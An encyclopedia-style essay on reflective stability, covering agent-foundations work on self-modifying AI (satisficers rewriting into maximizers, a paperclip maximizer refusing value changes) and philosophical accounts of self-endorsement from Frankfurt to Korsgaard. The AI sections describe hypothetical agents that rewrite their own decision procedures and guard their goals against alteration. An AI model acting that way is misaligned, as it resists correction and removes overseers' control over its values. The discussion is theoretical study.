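# Reflective stability: when an agent's way of evaluating things approves of itself

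## What it means for a procedure to approve itself

Reflective stability is a property of agents that can choose how they or their successors will make decisions. Such an agent can use its way of judging things to evaluate that way of judging. For example, a person may wonder whether to keep trusting first impressions, and a computer program with access to its own source code may consider rewriting its decision-making code. If the agent's current way of judging meets its own standard, the agent has no reason of its own to change it. The idea took its current form in research on self-modifying artificial intelligence, though philosophers had long asked whether a mind can endorse its own workings.

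### The terms

An *evaluative procedure* is the decision rule, set of values, or both that an agent uses to sort options into acceptable and unacceptable. "Buy the cheapest kettle that works" is a simple example. We say a procedure approves an option when an agent using that procedure would judge the option acceptable.

The *successor* is the agent that will act later, either a modified version of the present agent or a new one it builds. If a chess program writes the program that will play next year, the new program is its successor. The *menu* is the set of procedures the agent may choose from for its successor, and it always includes the agent's own. The kettle buyer's menu might include "cheapest that works" and "best reviews".

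A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence. *Expected utility* is the average of an option's possible utilities, each weighted by its probability, so for this machine an even chance of ten paperclips or none has an expected utility of 5. A *fixed point* is an input that a mapping returns unchanged. For example, 0 is the fixed point of halving, because halving changes every other number.

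The *approval set* of a procedure e on the menu M, written R(e), contains every procedure on M that e permits as its replacement. The definition uses "permits" rather than "ranks first" because some procedures never rank anything.

*Weak self-approval* is the condition that e belongs to R(e). An agent running e finds e among the acceptable choices, perhaps alongside others. *Strict self-approval* concerns some property that e has, such as caring only about paperclips, and it holds when everything in R(e) has that property too. (R(e) must also contain something, or an agent that rejected every candidate would pass by default.)

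When each procedure permits exactly one replacement, R is an ordinary mapping from procedures to procedures, and weak self-approval means that R maps e to itself, so e is a fixed point of R. When a procedure can permit several replacements, mathematicians still call e a fixed point if it belongs to the set that R assigns to it.

Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI theory that studies idealized reasoners, call weak self-approval "reflective consistency" and strict self-approval "reflective stability". Philosophers who work on decision theory call a theory that passes the weak test "self-recommending". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about "reflective consistency" in July 2008, in the essay *My Kind of Reflection*. The phrase took on a technical meaning in 2010, in Yudkowsky's monograph on timeless decision theory. Under that theory, an agent chooses as though it were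 settling the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. The monograph calls a decision theory reflectively inconsistent when an agent using it wishes it had a different algorithm.

Yudkowsky later described the two strengths in pages for Arbital, a reference site. According to the page *Reflective stability*, an agent is stable "in some regard" if it will only construct successors that think similarly in that regard. In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski uses the related term "tiling" in studying which properties of agents persist over time.

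### A satisficer and a maximizer

A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level, while a *maximizer* accepts only a plan with the highest expected utility available. Suppose a satisficer whose level is 5 must choose its successor's procedure from three options. It estimates that staying a satisficer has an expected utility of 6, becoming a maximizer 9, and acting at random 2.

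Two of these options meet the satisficer's threshold, so R(satisficer) = {satisficer, maximizer}. The satisficer passes the weak test because it approves itself, but it fails the strict test for the property "is a satisficer" because it would also accept a successor that isn't one. A maximizer with the same menu and estimates permits only the option worth 9, so R(maximizer) = {maximizer}, and it passes both tests. Even an agent that acts at random passes the weak test if it permits whatever it might pick, because its approval set is then the entire menu.

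The maximizer usually scores higher than the satisficer, as it does in these numbers. Stuart Armstrong explained why in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A maximizer always takes the option with the higher expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not, so by the satisficer's own utility function a maximizing successor is generally worth at least as much. Armstrong added that working out a plan to reach the target may be complicated, while a self-improving agent may find it simple to rewrite itself as a maximizer, which can then work out the plan. The satisficer still need not convert if remaining a satisficer is also good enough. Its rule does not rank acceptable options, so it needs a tie-breaker to choose between them.

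### What the verdict depends on

Whether a satisficer is reflectively stable depends partly on the menu. If the maximizer is removed, the satisficer permits only itself, so it passes the strict test even though it hasn't changed. If the menu instead gains a second maximizer, worth 10 and identical to the first except that it computes faster, the original maximizer permits only the faster one and fails the weak test.

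That last result is less serious than it sounds, because a verdict also depends on the property being tested. A paperclip maximizer that replaces its slow planning program with a faster one still pursues the same utility function, so it is strictly self-approving with regard to valuing paperclips, even though its procedure as a whole is not in its own approval set. Strict self-approval is therefore the stronger condition only when both tests concern the same property. Both procedures that the satisficer permits also rank outcomes by the same utility function, so it is strictly self-approving in its values but not in its decision rule.

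Whether a procedure approves itself also depends on the agent's beliefs, since the 6, the 9 and the 2 are the agent's estimates and may be wrong. Armstrong mentions that the usual ordering might not hold if other agents penalize maximizers specifically for being maximizers. If the agent expects this penalty and lowers the maximizer's score from 9 to 4, the satisficer, with its bar at 5, now permits only itself. The maximizer also permits only the satisficer, at 6, and so rejects itself.

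Whether a procedure approves itself also depends on the agent's beliefs about its own ignorance. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski finds several flaws in a version of the argument that a maximizer must always approve itself because it does whatever it judges best. An agent with limited computing power may not know what it will end up choosing, and might prefer to commit now to a reasonably good option. It can also expect another procedure to give more accurate answers. For example, a reasoner who cannot factor a large number can still trust probabilities from an accurate factoring program, and can prefer them to its own without knowing what they are.

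Finally, whether a procedure approves of itself depends on the situation the agent expects to face, which explains a disagreement in the literature. Arbital classes the satisficer as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, which matches the worked example. Armstrong (2017), in *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, says it is not even reflectively consistent, because in some situations a satisficer will prefer becoming a maximizer to staying as it is.

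A reader of Armstrong's 2011 essay, posting as BruceyB, had described such a situation. Sally the satisficer wants an expected 9 paperclips, and she goes on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she goes home with 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she will take the 9, because 9 is enough, so her expected utility is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would turn down the 9 and take the 10, so her expected utility would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it. R(Sally) therefore contains the maximizer but not Sally.

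The two verdicts on satisficers are compatible because they apply to different situations. Arbital's holds where staying a satisficer is good enough, and Armstrong's applies where it is not. Even Sally's case depends on the details of her design. If she settled her whole strategy before the toss, instead of deciding move by move, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would have nothing to rewrite. If her utility function stopped rising at 9 paperclips, she would be a maximizer of a capped quantity. Both versions of her would then be worth 8.5, and she would have no reason to prefer either.

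Armstrong's 2017 essay describes a stranger design, the doubly bounded satisficer, which aims for an expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. A maximizer will often overshoot the upper bound, but whether the agent permits one as its successor depends on where the bounds are set. Suppose the agent will see two numbers drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 and receive whichever one it chooses as its utility. Choosing at random yields ½ on average, and choosing the larger yields ⅔. If the bounds are set narrowly around ½, the agent rejects the maximizer and permits a successor that chooses at random, but if they are set narrowly around ⅔, it permits the maximizer.

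Whether a decision theory approves of itself also depends on which situations the agent considers. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (January 2008), Yudkowsky observed that an AI following causal decision theory, which weighs only what an act causes, will rewrite itself if it considers in advance that it might meet a predictor that rewards a different disposition. An AI that never considers this has no such reason to rewrite itself.

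### What self-approval is not

An agent that never changes may still disapprove of itself, because it may lack the means to change. Yudkowsky's 2010 definition depends on what the agent wishes, so an agent that cannot modify itself can still fail the test by regretting the algorithm it has. A man who despises his own impulsiveness but cannot shed it fails in this way. When an agent lacks the power to choose, the test depends on which procedures it would permit if it could choose. Demski distinguishes the system of reasoning that someone uses from the one they endorse, and reserves "reflective consistency" for the case where the two are the same.

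A procedure can approve of itself without being good. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he foresees the killings and objects to them now. A paperclip maximizer would refuse to stop wanting paperclips for the same kind of reason. If an AI has trouble with general relativity, it can be expected to overcome this as it improves itself, because the gap is a defect by its own standards. But wanting paperclips is not a defect by a paperclip maximizer's standards, so self-improvement need not remove that desire, however much the AI improves.

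An agent can still welcome some changes to its values. Demski grants that agents will tend to protect themselves against arbitrary changes like the one Gandhi refuses, but adds that Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of reasoning with probabilities, does not guarantee that an agent's current utility function is the best one.

Yudkowsky's monograph points out that an agent can be consistent trivially, by placing value on its own algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. A rule of choosing by alphabetical order can also approve itself. An agent that follows it will pick its own rule from the list "alphabetical choice, causal decision theory, maximizing", though not if the list includes an option that comes earlier in the alphabet. Similarly, *My Kind of Reflection* notes that five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will an imaginary map and four copies of it. Yudkowsky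 therefore treats reflective consistency as a side effect of pursuing one's goals competently and denies that it is a special reason for trust.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a way of deciding is faulty, either. The monograph describes a dilemma called the Alphabetical Box, and the 2008 essay on Newcomb's problem sketched a similar one. A powerful being rewards people whose brains choose by alphabetical order and gives nothing to those who pick the same option for another reason. Almost any sensible agent that expected to meet this being would want to start choosing alphabetically. But it would be odd to conclude that its old way of deciding had been irrational, because the being pays for a particular mental routine, and no choice made by a different routine could have earned the money.

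The philosopher Michael Titelbaum uses the term "fixed point" for a different idea. *Rationality's Fixed Point* defends his Fixed Point Thesis: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." A false belief can ordinarily be rational if the evidence was misleading. Titelbaum holds that this is never so for false beliefs about what rationality requires, at least where people can know the truth without experience. His argument starts from the premise that akrasia, roughly believing or intending against one's own view of what is rational, is irrational. One consequence is that when two equally informed people disagree, the one who initially judged the evidence correctly should keep their view.

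Titelbaum's thesis links false beliefs about rationality to failures of rationality. It doesn't cover which procedures an agent would permit as replacements for its own. An alphabetizer might believe that rationality demands alphabetical order. On Titelbaum's view that belief is a rational mistake, but it doesn't prevent the alphabetizer from approving itself. An agent with no false beliefs about rationality could still fail to approve itself, if learning about the Alphabetical Box made it wish for a different algorithm.

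Mathematicians ask whether a mapping has a fixed point and, if so, how many. Adding one to a number has none, halving has one (0), and squaring has two (0 and 1). The same questions apply to procedures that approve themselves. A menu might contain no such procedure. Demski quotes a joke of Yudkowsky's in which moral rules require us to judge acts by their consequences, good people follow rules, and what really works is cultivating virtue. If the joke were true, each of these three approaches to ethics would recommend one of the others, in a circle, and none would recommend itself. A menu might also contain several self-approving procedures, as Gandhi and the paperclip maximizer suggest, though some further condition might narrow the field. Under the bare definition, an agent doesn't need a utility function to have such a fixed point. Its procedure only has to divide the menu into permitted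 and not permitted, which the alphabetizer does without assigning a number to anything. It is much less clear whether a procedure worth having could do the same and still approve itself when the menu offers something better.

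## Desires about desires: Frankfurt's account of endorsement and its regress

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson 1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of how people endorse their own motives. Frankfurt wanted to explain free will and personhood, and did not ask which procedure an agent would choose for its successor. But his account runs into a problem that any theory of self-approval has to face. If a motive counts as yours because you approve of it, the theory must also explain what makes the approval yours.

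### Three addicts

A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as eat. A *second-order desire* is a desire about which desires to have or act on. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats people addicted to narcotics and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it, and may even make sure none is within reach.

The doctor wants to have a craving without wanting to act on it. A *second-order volition*, by contrast, is a desire that a certain desire be one's will, which is Frankfurt's word for the desire that actually moves a person to act. A student has one if they want to be moved by their desire to study rather than their desire to look at their phone. In Frankfurt's view, having such volitions makes someone a person. They need not be moral or even well considered, since people can form them on a whim.

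Frankfurt illustrated the idea with three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him, even though the craving is one of his desires. The *wanton* addict has no second-order volitions. He may have the same conflicting desires, and may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire he acts on. (Frankfurt thought that all animals and very young children are wantons.) The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and if the craving began to fade he would try to revive it.

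Frankfurt denied that the willing addict's will is free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But the addict also wants the craving to move him, so Frankfurt held that he takes the drug of his own free will. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, distinguishes two ideas of freedom here: the power to have had a different will, which the addict lacks, and harmony between the will he has and the will he wants, which he enjoys. Harmony is the one that bears on self-approval, because an agent may approve of what it is even if it cannot change itself.

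People can bring their two orders of desire into harmony by changing either one. The unwilling addict could lose the craving or stop minding it. *It's Easy Being Free* argues that, on theories of this kind in general, an agent whose two orders disagree can revise the second-order volition to fit the first-order desire. This may even be the more rational course, if second-order volitions respond better to reasons. Rostbøll finds this possibility worrying, because a willing addict may believe that he endorses his craving freely when he has adapted his endorsement to a craving he could not beat.

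### The regress

The regress objection to Frankfurt's account has four premises:

1. An agent can have a desire that is not the agent's own in the sense that matters. The unwilling addict's craving is an example.
2. A desire is the agent's own only if the agent endorses it.
3. To endorse a desire is to have a higher-order desire that it should win.
4. A higher-order desire can make a lower one the agent's own only if it is the agent's own too.

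Suppose a woman wants to go running, and wants to act on this desire rather than on her desire to stay in bed. Her desire to run is her own only if the second-order desire behind it is also her own. That requires a third-order desire, which requires a fourth, and so on. Nobody seems to have infinitely many desires of this kind, which would mean that nobody's desires are their own.

We could stop the regress by dropping the fourth premise and allowing a higher-order desire to endorse a lower one without being the agent's own. But then it is unclear why it should have any authority over the desires below it. The philosopher Gary Watson made this objection in *Free Agency* (1975), arguing that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. An addict could have second-order desires on both sides and not care which of them won,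 and would then be a wanton about those second-order desires.

An infinite series of desires would not help either. An addict could have an endless series of desires above the craving, each supporting the one below it, and another above the desire to quit. Every desire in both series would have support, but we still couldn't tell which of the two the addict endorses. Keith Lehrer avoids the need for such a series by letting a preference support itself.

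Watson responded to the regress by denying that endorsing a desire means having a desire about it, and distinguished valuing something from wanting it. An agent's *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with the agent's factual beliefs and probability estimates, yields judgments about what is best to do, all things considered. The *motivational system* is the set of considerations that actually move the agent to act. The two systems largely overlap but can differ, and people act unfreely when a motive moves them against their own judgment of what is best.

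In Watson's example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value in the opponent's injury, so the urge is not a small reason outweighed by bigger ones. Watson added that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires should win. Once they have an answer, they will also want the matching desire to move them, so second-order volitions follow from judgments of value and do not give those judgments their authority.

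One could also ask Watson why an agent's values represent the agent's own point of view. The reply is that nobody can coherently disown all of their values at once. A man brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may come to reject that attitude, but only on the basis of other values he still holds. If he disowned every value he had, he would have no point of view from which to disown anything. This is a good reason to treat values differently from cravings, but it does not show that the man's values are good, or that he would keep them if he could choose others.

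### Frankfurt's three answers

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in the 1971 paper, granting that there is no theoretical limit to the series of higher orders and that perhaps only common sense and fatigue keep people from climbing it forever. But someone who identifies decisively with a desire has a better reason to stop, because the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If we ask a man who is fully committed to concentrating on his work whether he wants to want to concentrate on it, he can answer that the question does not arise. Frankfurt thought it mattered little whether we explain this answer by saying that the commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires or that it removes the point of asking.

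The choice does matter if we are looking for a fixed point. A desire to work and a desire to be moved by that desire have different objects, so the desire changes from one order to the next, but the agent's verdict can stay the same. We can therefore look for a fixed point in the mapping from the verdict at one order to the verdict at the next. If each "yes" leads to another "yes", as in the explanation with endless confirming desires, then "yes" is a fixed point of this mapping. If the question has no point at the next order, there is no further verdict, and Frankfurt has described a stopping rule instead.

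Watson objected that if calling a commitment decisive just means that the agent refuses to form desires of any higher order, the refusal is arbitrary. He also argued that if acts of commitment make a desire the agent's own, higher-order desires seem unnecessary, because a person can commit directly to a course of action.

Frankfurt's second answer came in 1987, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*. By then he accepted that a desire gains no authority merely from being of a higher order. He also admitted that his earlier talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. The new answer compares a person's reflection on their desires with a calculation. Someone who has worked out a sum could keep checking it without limit. At some point they adopt the result without reservation, because they believe that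 any further accurate check would give the same result. Frankfurt argued that stopping there is not arbitrary, and that a person can likewise stop reviewing their desires once no conflict or doubt remains. He called this a decision, and held that by making it a person makes the desire fully their own.

This is the clearest fixed point of the three. The mapping takes a person's current answer to the answer they would have after another accurate review. If a column of figures comes to 412 and adding it again gives 412, then 412 is a fixed point. The person doesn't have to carry out every check, but does need to be right about how the checks would come out. Whether repeated reviews would ever settle on an answer is a separate question. The comparison also answers the objection that stopping is arbitrary, since someone who stops because more checking would change nothing differs from someone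 who stops out of boredom.

The comparison is also weaker because a column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone adds it up, while it is less clear what a second-order volition could be correct about. Frankfurt's later work suggests a possible answer. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) claims that what people should care about depends on a fact, which is what they already care about. A further review could be accurate about that fact. But the woman in bed would learn from it only what her attitudes are, and Watson wanted to know what gives some of them authority over the others.

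Checks may also agree only because they share the same error. A clerk who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will get the same wrong total every time, because each check relies on that belief and none tests it.

Other critics objected to the role of decisions. Rostbøll credits Michael Bratman with noticing that people can make decisions unwittingly and not identify with them. David Velleman compared Frankfurt's remedy for inner conflict with the illness of the "Rat Man", a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. According to Peeters, Velleman thought the mixed feelings harmed the patient less than his effort to disown the hatred. Frankfurt replied that the patient had pushed his hatred out of consciousness, and that identifying with the love does not require this. That reply seems fair, but the case still shows how someone could review his attitudes and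 find no conflict because he had repressed one of them.

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt replaced decision with *satisfaction*. The person still needs a higher-order desire that endorses the lower one, but must also be satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction is a state of the person's whole mind that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition" (quoted in Peeters). Since this state isn't a further desire or judgment, it doesn't need another desire to endorse it, and so the regress does not start.

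Satisfaction is also a fixed point, but of a different mapping, one that takes a person's whole state of mind to the state their own tendencies would lead to. If none of those tendencies pushes toward change, the state maps to itself. Physicists call this an equilibrium, and it does not require approval, since a stone at the bottom of a well is in equilibrium. Frankfurt therefore added that the absence of any inclination to change must be reflective, meaning that it must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with them.

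Some equilibria are also more stable than others. Frankfurt later gave the example of someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb. This person is willing to act on the desire but would not mind losing it. To care about something, in contrast, is to want to go on wanting it and to be ready to revive the desire if it fades, as the willing addict would. Neither person is conflicted, but the addict's desire is like a ball in a bowl, which rolls back when pushed, while the desire to flick away the crumb is like a ball on a flat table, which stays wherever someone pushes it.

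### Apathy and implanted desires

A man may be so depressed that he has no inclination to change anything about himself, yet still have a second-order volition from before the depression, such as wanting his sense of duty to get him to work. He would meet the 1992 definition of satisfaction if its reflective condition were dropped. Frankfurt's first two answers exclude him more easily. The 1971 account requires a decisive commitment, and the 1987 account requires a belief that further inquiry would lead to the same conclusion, but he has neither because he has merely become too tired to ask.

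Frankfurt's reflective condition would also exclude him if his inertia has nothing to do with any evaluation. But some depressed people think about their lives at length and conclude that no change would be worth the effort. Their inertia comes from an evaluation, even if depression has distorted it. The later lectures do not settle the matter. Frankfurt wrote there that people may consent to their own attitudes "in weary resignation", and took from Spinoza the ideal of acquiescing in being the person one is, perhaps without enthusiasm. He did require willing acceptance, so lethargy alone is not enough, but it is hard to see how he could distinguish resigned acceptance from the depressed kind without saying something about which evaluations are sound.

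Satisfaction also has a healthier form. Rostbøll notes that Frankfurt's satisfied person may know that their condition could be improved without any net loss, and not care. Such a person resembles a satisficer. There isn't necessarily anything wrong with someone who is content with a decent life and does not look for the best one.

Suppose a scientist secretly implants a first-order desire in a woman. Frankfurt's account allows that she could reject it, as a father does in one of his examples. The father loves his son but suddenly finds in himself a desire to kill him. The desire revolts him and he does not identify with it, so it gives him no reason to act on it, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh.

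But the scientist might implant her highest desire, the one by which she judges all the others. Then she has no higher attitude with which to reject it. She can commit to it decisively, and she can expect further reviews to agree, since she would use the implanted desire to carry them out. She may also feel no inclination to change. The desire would then be her own by any of Frankfurt's three answers. Watson raised a similar case, the citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to want the lives it gives them. They might well have second-order volitions that work perfectly. Watson conceded that the origin of a person's attitudes is a problem for the theory of valuational systems too.

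Frankfurt accepted that people can be responsible for acting on a desire that someone else deliberately gave them. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, he considers a willing addict whose addiction was deliberately caused by another person, and suggests that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who flick two switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. In the 2005 lectures he goes further, arguing that what counts is people's present effort to define and manage themselves, however they came to be as they are.

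Many readers will find this hard to accept as an account of freedom, and Watson thought brainwashing needed separate treatment, but it seems right as an account of self-approval. The standards and beliefs that determine whether an agent approves of itself can be the same whether they came from a scientist or from an ordinary childhood. The agent's history matters to its self-approval only when its own standards make it matter. For example, if the woman's highest desire is to be free of other people's manipulation, she will start to disapprove of that desire when she learns who put it there.

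### Satisfaction and the wanton

Rostbøll argues that satisfaction turns Frankfurt's free person back into something very like a wanton, who does not care about his will. As Frankfurt described satisfaction in 1992, a person does not have to think, adopt or accept anything to be satisfied, but just happens to be. Frankfurt would answer that the satisfied person's lack of restlessness is reflective. But Rostbøll doubts that people can evaluate their condition without comparing it with how things might be, and so taking a stance, which the definition of satisfaction was meant to make unnecessary. Frankfurt had also written in 1987 that it was unclear how to explain reflexivity without a hierarchy of desires. So it seems that either satisfaction involves an evaluation, and we can ask what gives that evaluation its authority, or it doesn't, and the person is a wanton about his highest-order desires.

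The charge is partly unfair. The satisfied person has an endorsing higher-order desire, which the wanton lacks, so they are not a wanton about ordinary desires such as the craving for a drug. A state of mind can also result from an evaluation without being one. Someone who has checked that the stove is off feels calm because they checked, and has no inclination to go home and check again. Satisfaction might likewise result from an earlier evaluation and require no new one.

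This reply preserves the reflective condition, but Rostbøll's question now applies to the earlier evaluation, which the person made by a standard they may simply have happened to have. Frankfurt would probably agree but deny that this is a defect. According to the 2005 lectures, people cannot help caring about some things, and someone who suspended all their convictions could not begin to ask what it would be reasonable to care about. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* likewise argues that critics often miss Frankfurt's aim, which was to avoid passivity in *how* people care about things while accepting that some caring is beyond their control.

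Rostbøll would add further tests, borrowed from Richard Double, including self-knowledge, a readiness to examine one's desires impartially, and the intelligence to draw sound inferences. An addict might know that the drug will kill him early, want to live more than he wants the drug, and still conclude that he endorses his addiction. He fails the test of intelligence, so his endorsement is not free. These tests distinguish better endorsements from worse ones, but they are Double's and Rostbøll's standards, and an addict who does not share them can fail every test and still approve of himself.

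### Bratman's policies

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman tried to explain where an endorsement gets its authority without appealing to ever higher orders of desire. He proposed that the attitudes that represent an agent's own standpoint are policies. Plans and policies differ from desires in two ways. People can comfortably want two incompatible things, but they cannot sensibly plan to do both. They also tend to keep a plan until they have a reason to reconsider it.

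A *self-governing policy* is a policy about which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. A man with a temper might adopt a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge. He may still feel the desire every week, but he doesn't treat it as a reason when he decides what to do.

This gives Bratman an answer to Watson's complaint that a second-order desire is just one more desire competing with the rest. The man's policy has authority because it connects what he decides today with how he reasons next year. Bratman follows a tradition going back to John Locke in thinking that such connections help to make someone the same person over time. A passing desire of any order does not provide them. Bratman also keeps a modest version of satisfaction, in which a policy has authority only if it does not conflict with the agent's other self-governing policies. This is easier to establish than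 the absence of every inclination to change.

Bratman's account handles apathy better than satisfaction alone does. The depressed man may have no inclination to change, but unless some policy organizes his deliberation, his inertia is not endorsement. The wanton has no such policies either. The account doesn't help with implanted attitudes, because a policy that a scientist implanted could organize a woman's life just as well as one she adopted herself.

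Policies are also relevant to successors, since a person who adopts a policy today is trying to settle how a later self will reason. But the policy settles only how that later self will treat certain desires. The man with a temper might keep his policy about revenge and still wish he had a different way of deciding which policies to adopt.

### From endorsing desires to endorsing the standpoint

An agent judges its desires from a *standpoint*, e, which may consist of higher-order desires, values or policies. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman mainly explain what it is for e to endorse a desire. The standpoint approves of itself only if it belongs to R(e), the set of things it approves.

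An agent can endorse a desire without endorsing the standard by which she judges it, or endorse the standard without endorsing the desire. A novelist might judge each of her desires by whether it helps her finish more books. By this standard, she endorses her desire to write every morning. She then notices that writers who measure everything by output finish fewer books than writers who follow their interests. Judging by her own standard, she concludes that she should replace it, so she endorses the desire but not the standard by which she endorses it. The unwilling addict may be in the opposite position, hating the desire that moves him but content with the standards by which he judges it.

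Watson's argument that nobody can disown all their values at once does not close this gap. The novelist uses her own standpoint to conclude that she would do better with another, just as Sally the satisficer concluded that she should become a maximizer. Frankfurt's satisfaction comes closer, because it is a state of the whole mind and so includes the standpoint. Satisfaction includes weak self-approval if the reflective condition means that a person has evaluated their standards by those same standards and found them acceptable. It does not if the condition means only that they feel no inclination to change, since a depressed woman may think poorly of her standards and still feel no inclination to change them.

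A standpoint also relies on beliefs, and it is hard to see how an account built on desires could cover them. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) observes that a belief does not seem to become someone's own just because they have a higher-order desire to hold it. The novelist's verdict on her standard depended on a belief about which writers finish more books. To decide whether to keep her whole way of judging things, she would also have to ask whether her way of forming such beliefs is reliable. Wanting to keep forming beliefs that way would not show that it is.

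## Approval that loops back on itself: Hume, Korsgaard and Lehrer

Frankfurt's regress starts because each endorsement comes from a level above the thing it endorses. A person avoids the regress by using the same faculty to judge other things and then to judge the faculty itself. A faculty is any capacity for reaching verdicts, such as reasoning or conscience. Saying that a faculty approves of itself means that a person who applies it to itself gets a favorable answer.

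### Reason and the moral sense

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reasoning does badly on this test. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but people make mistakes applying them, so a merchant who has added up a long account should ask how often he adds correctly. He should then ask how good he is at estimating that, and so on. Each question adds a new doubt, and Hume concluded that no belief could survive them all, because "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*."

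Suppose the merchant is 90 percent confident in his total. He then allows a 10 percent chance that this estimate is worthless, in which case he would give the total even odds. His confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. If he keeps repeating the review with the same 10 percent doubt, it falls to 0.824, then to about 0.79, and approaches 0.5, the fixed point of this mapping. A merchant who reached that point would have suspended judgment, as Hume predicted.

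But this happens only if the doubts stay large enough. If the merchant's second doubt is 1 percent, his third 0.1 percent, and so on, his confidence levels off at about 0.856. Hume's premise is mathematically false, because an endless series of shrinking losses can have a small total. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, the philosopher David Stove ranked Hume's argument among the worst that ever took in "a man of genius". Hume still has a weaker point, which is that the merchant needs some ground for thinking that his doubts shrink, and he can get it only by more reasoning.

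Hume kept believing things, and held that people can no more stop judging than stop breathing. After the first review or two, he wrote, the mental effort becomes strained and further doubts barely affect the imagination. On this account, we go on using a faculty that fails its own test because we cannot give it up.

In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of the *Treatise*, Hume reached a more favorable verdict on the moral sense, our capacity to feel approval and disapproval of people's characters. He had traced this capacity to sympathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings. We approve of a stranger's kindness because we share a little in the pleasure it brings to others. We approve of the moral sense too, because a disposition to be pleased by helpful people is itself helpful, and so is the sympathy behind it. Hume therefore thought that the moral sense "must certainly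 acquire new force" when we apply it to itself and its origins.

In *A Progress of Sentiments* (1991), Annette Baier read the whole *Treatise* as a search for a way of thinking that could pass this kind of test. Hume had written that a mind that has failed in its duties to others can never "bear its own survey", and Baier took the ability to do so as his general standard. In her reading, solitary reasoning fails it in the first book, and morality, which people practice together, passes it in the third.

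### Korsgaard and the lawyer

In *The Sources of Normativity*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1992) turned this reading into an explicit test. She asked what makes moral claims *normative*, meaning that they have authority over what people do and don't merely describe it. On the view she attributes to Hume, a faculty's verdicts are normative if the faculty gives a positive verdict on itself and its own operations. This is weak self-approval, applied to a faculty instead of a decision rule.

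As with decision rules, the result depends on what the person believes. Bernard Mandeville suggested, with some irony, that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard points out that our commitment to morality would not survive the belief that Mandeville was right, because nobody would give up their heart's desire for a politician's convenience. The same conscience could therefore pass the test if the person believes Hume's account of its origin and fail if they believe Mandeville's.

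Korsgaard traces the test to Francis Hutcheson, an older contemporary of Hume. Hutcheson's opponents noted that we would think badly of a moral sense that approved of malice. They argued that this judgment would be trivial if it came from our own moral sense, which approves of benevolence, so it must rest on something else. Hutcheson replied that we have to judge a moral sense from some point of view, and that the only ones available are the moral sense itself, concern for others, and self-interest. If we set all of these aside, we can't coherently ask whether anything is good.

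This suggests a broader test, which Korsgaard calls *reflective endorsement*: a person examines a faculty from every point of view they have. She finds it in Hume's later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, which argues that virtuous people are generally happier. If so, people can approve of morality out of self-interest as well as on moral grounds. The broader test is harder to pass. A moral sense that favored malice might approve of itself because it encourages malice, but anyone who cared about their own happiness would have a reason to get rid of it.

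Korsgaard nevertheless thinks Hume's version is incomplete, and she explains why with a story about a lawyer whose rich client has died, apparently leaving his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress it. She knows she would hate herself for doing so, but she has read Hume and knows that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts *generally* tend to undermine the system of justice. Her act would stay secret, harm nothing and fund useful research.

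The lawyer may conclude that her disapproval is poorly grounded in this case. Hume could reply that she will feel it anyway, because sympathy makes her see herself as others would see her. Korsgaard answers that this is the wrong kind of defense, because even if the feeling stopped the lawyer, she would no longer think it gave her a reason, and she would cure herself of it if she could.

We can restate the problem in terms of the menu. If the lawyer can only keep her moral sense or lose it, she keeps it. If the menu also offers a moral sense that makes exceptions for secret and useful injustices, she may judge that one better. Hume's moral sense can approve of itself as a general disposition without approving of everything it leads people to feel. (Korsgaard grants that the lawyer might find reasons to follow the rule strictly after all, but if those reasons concern only the rule's usefulness,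 the lawyer has become a utilitarian and left Hume's theory behind.)

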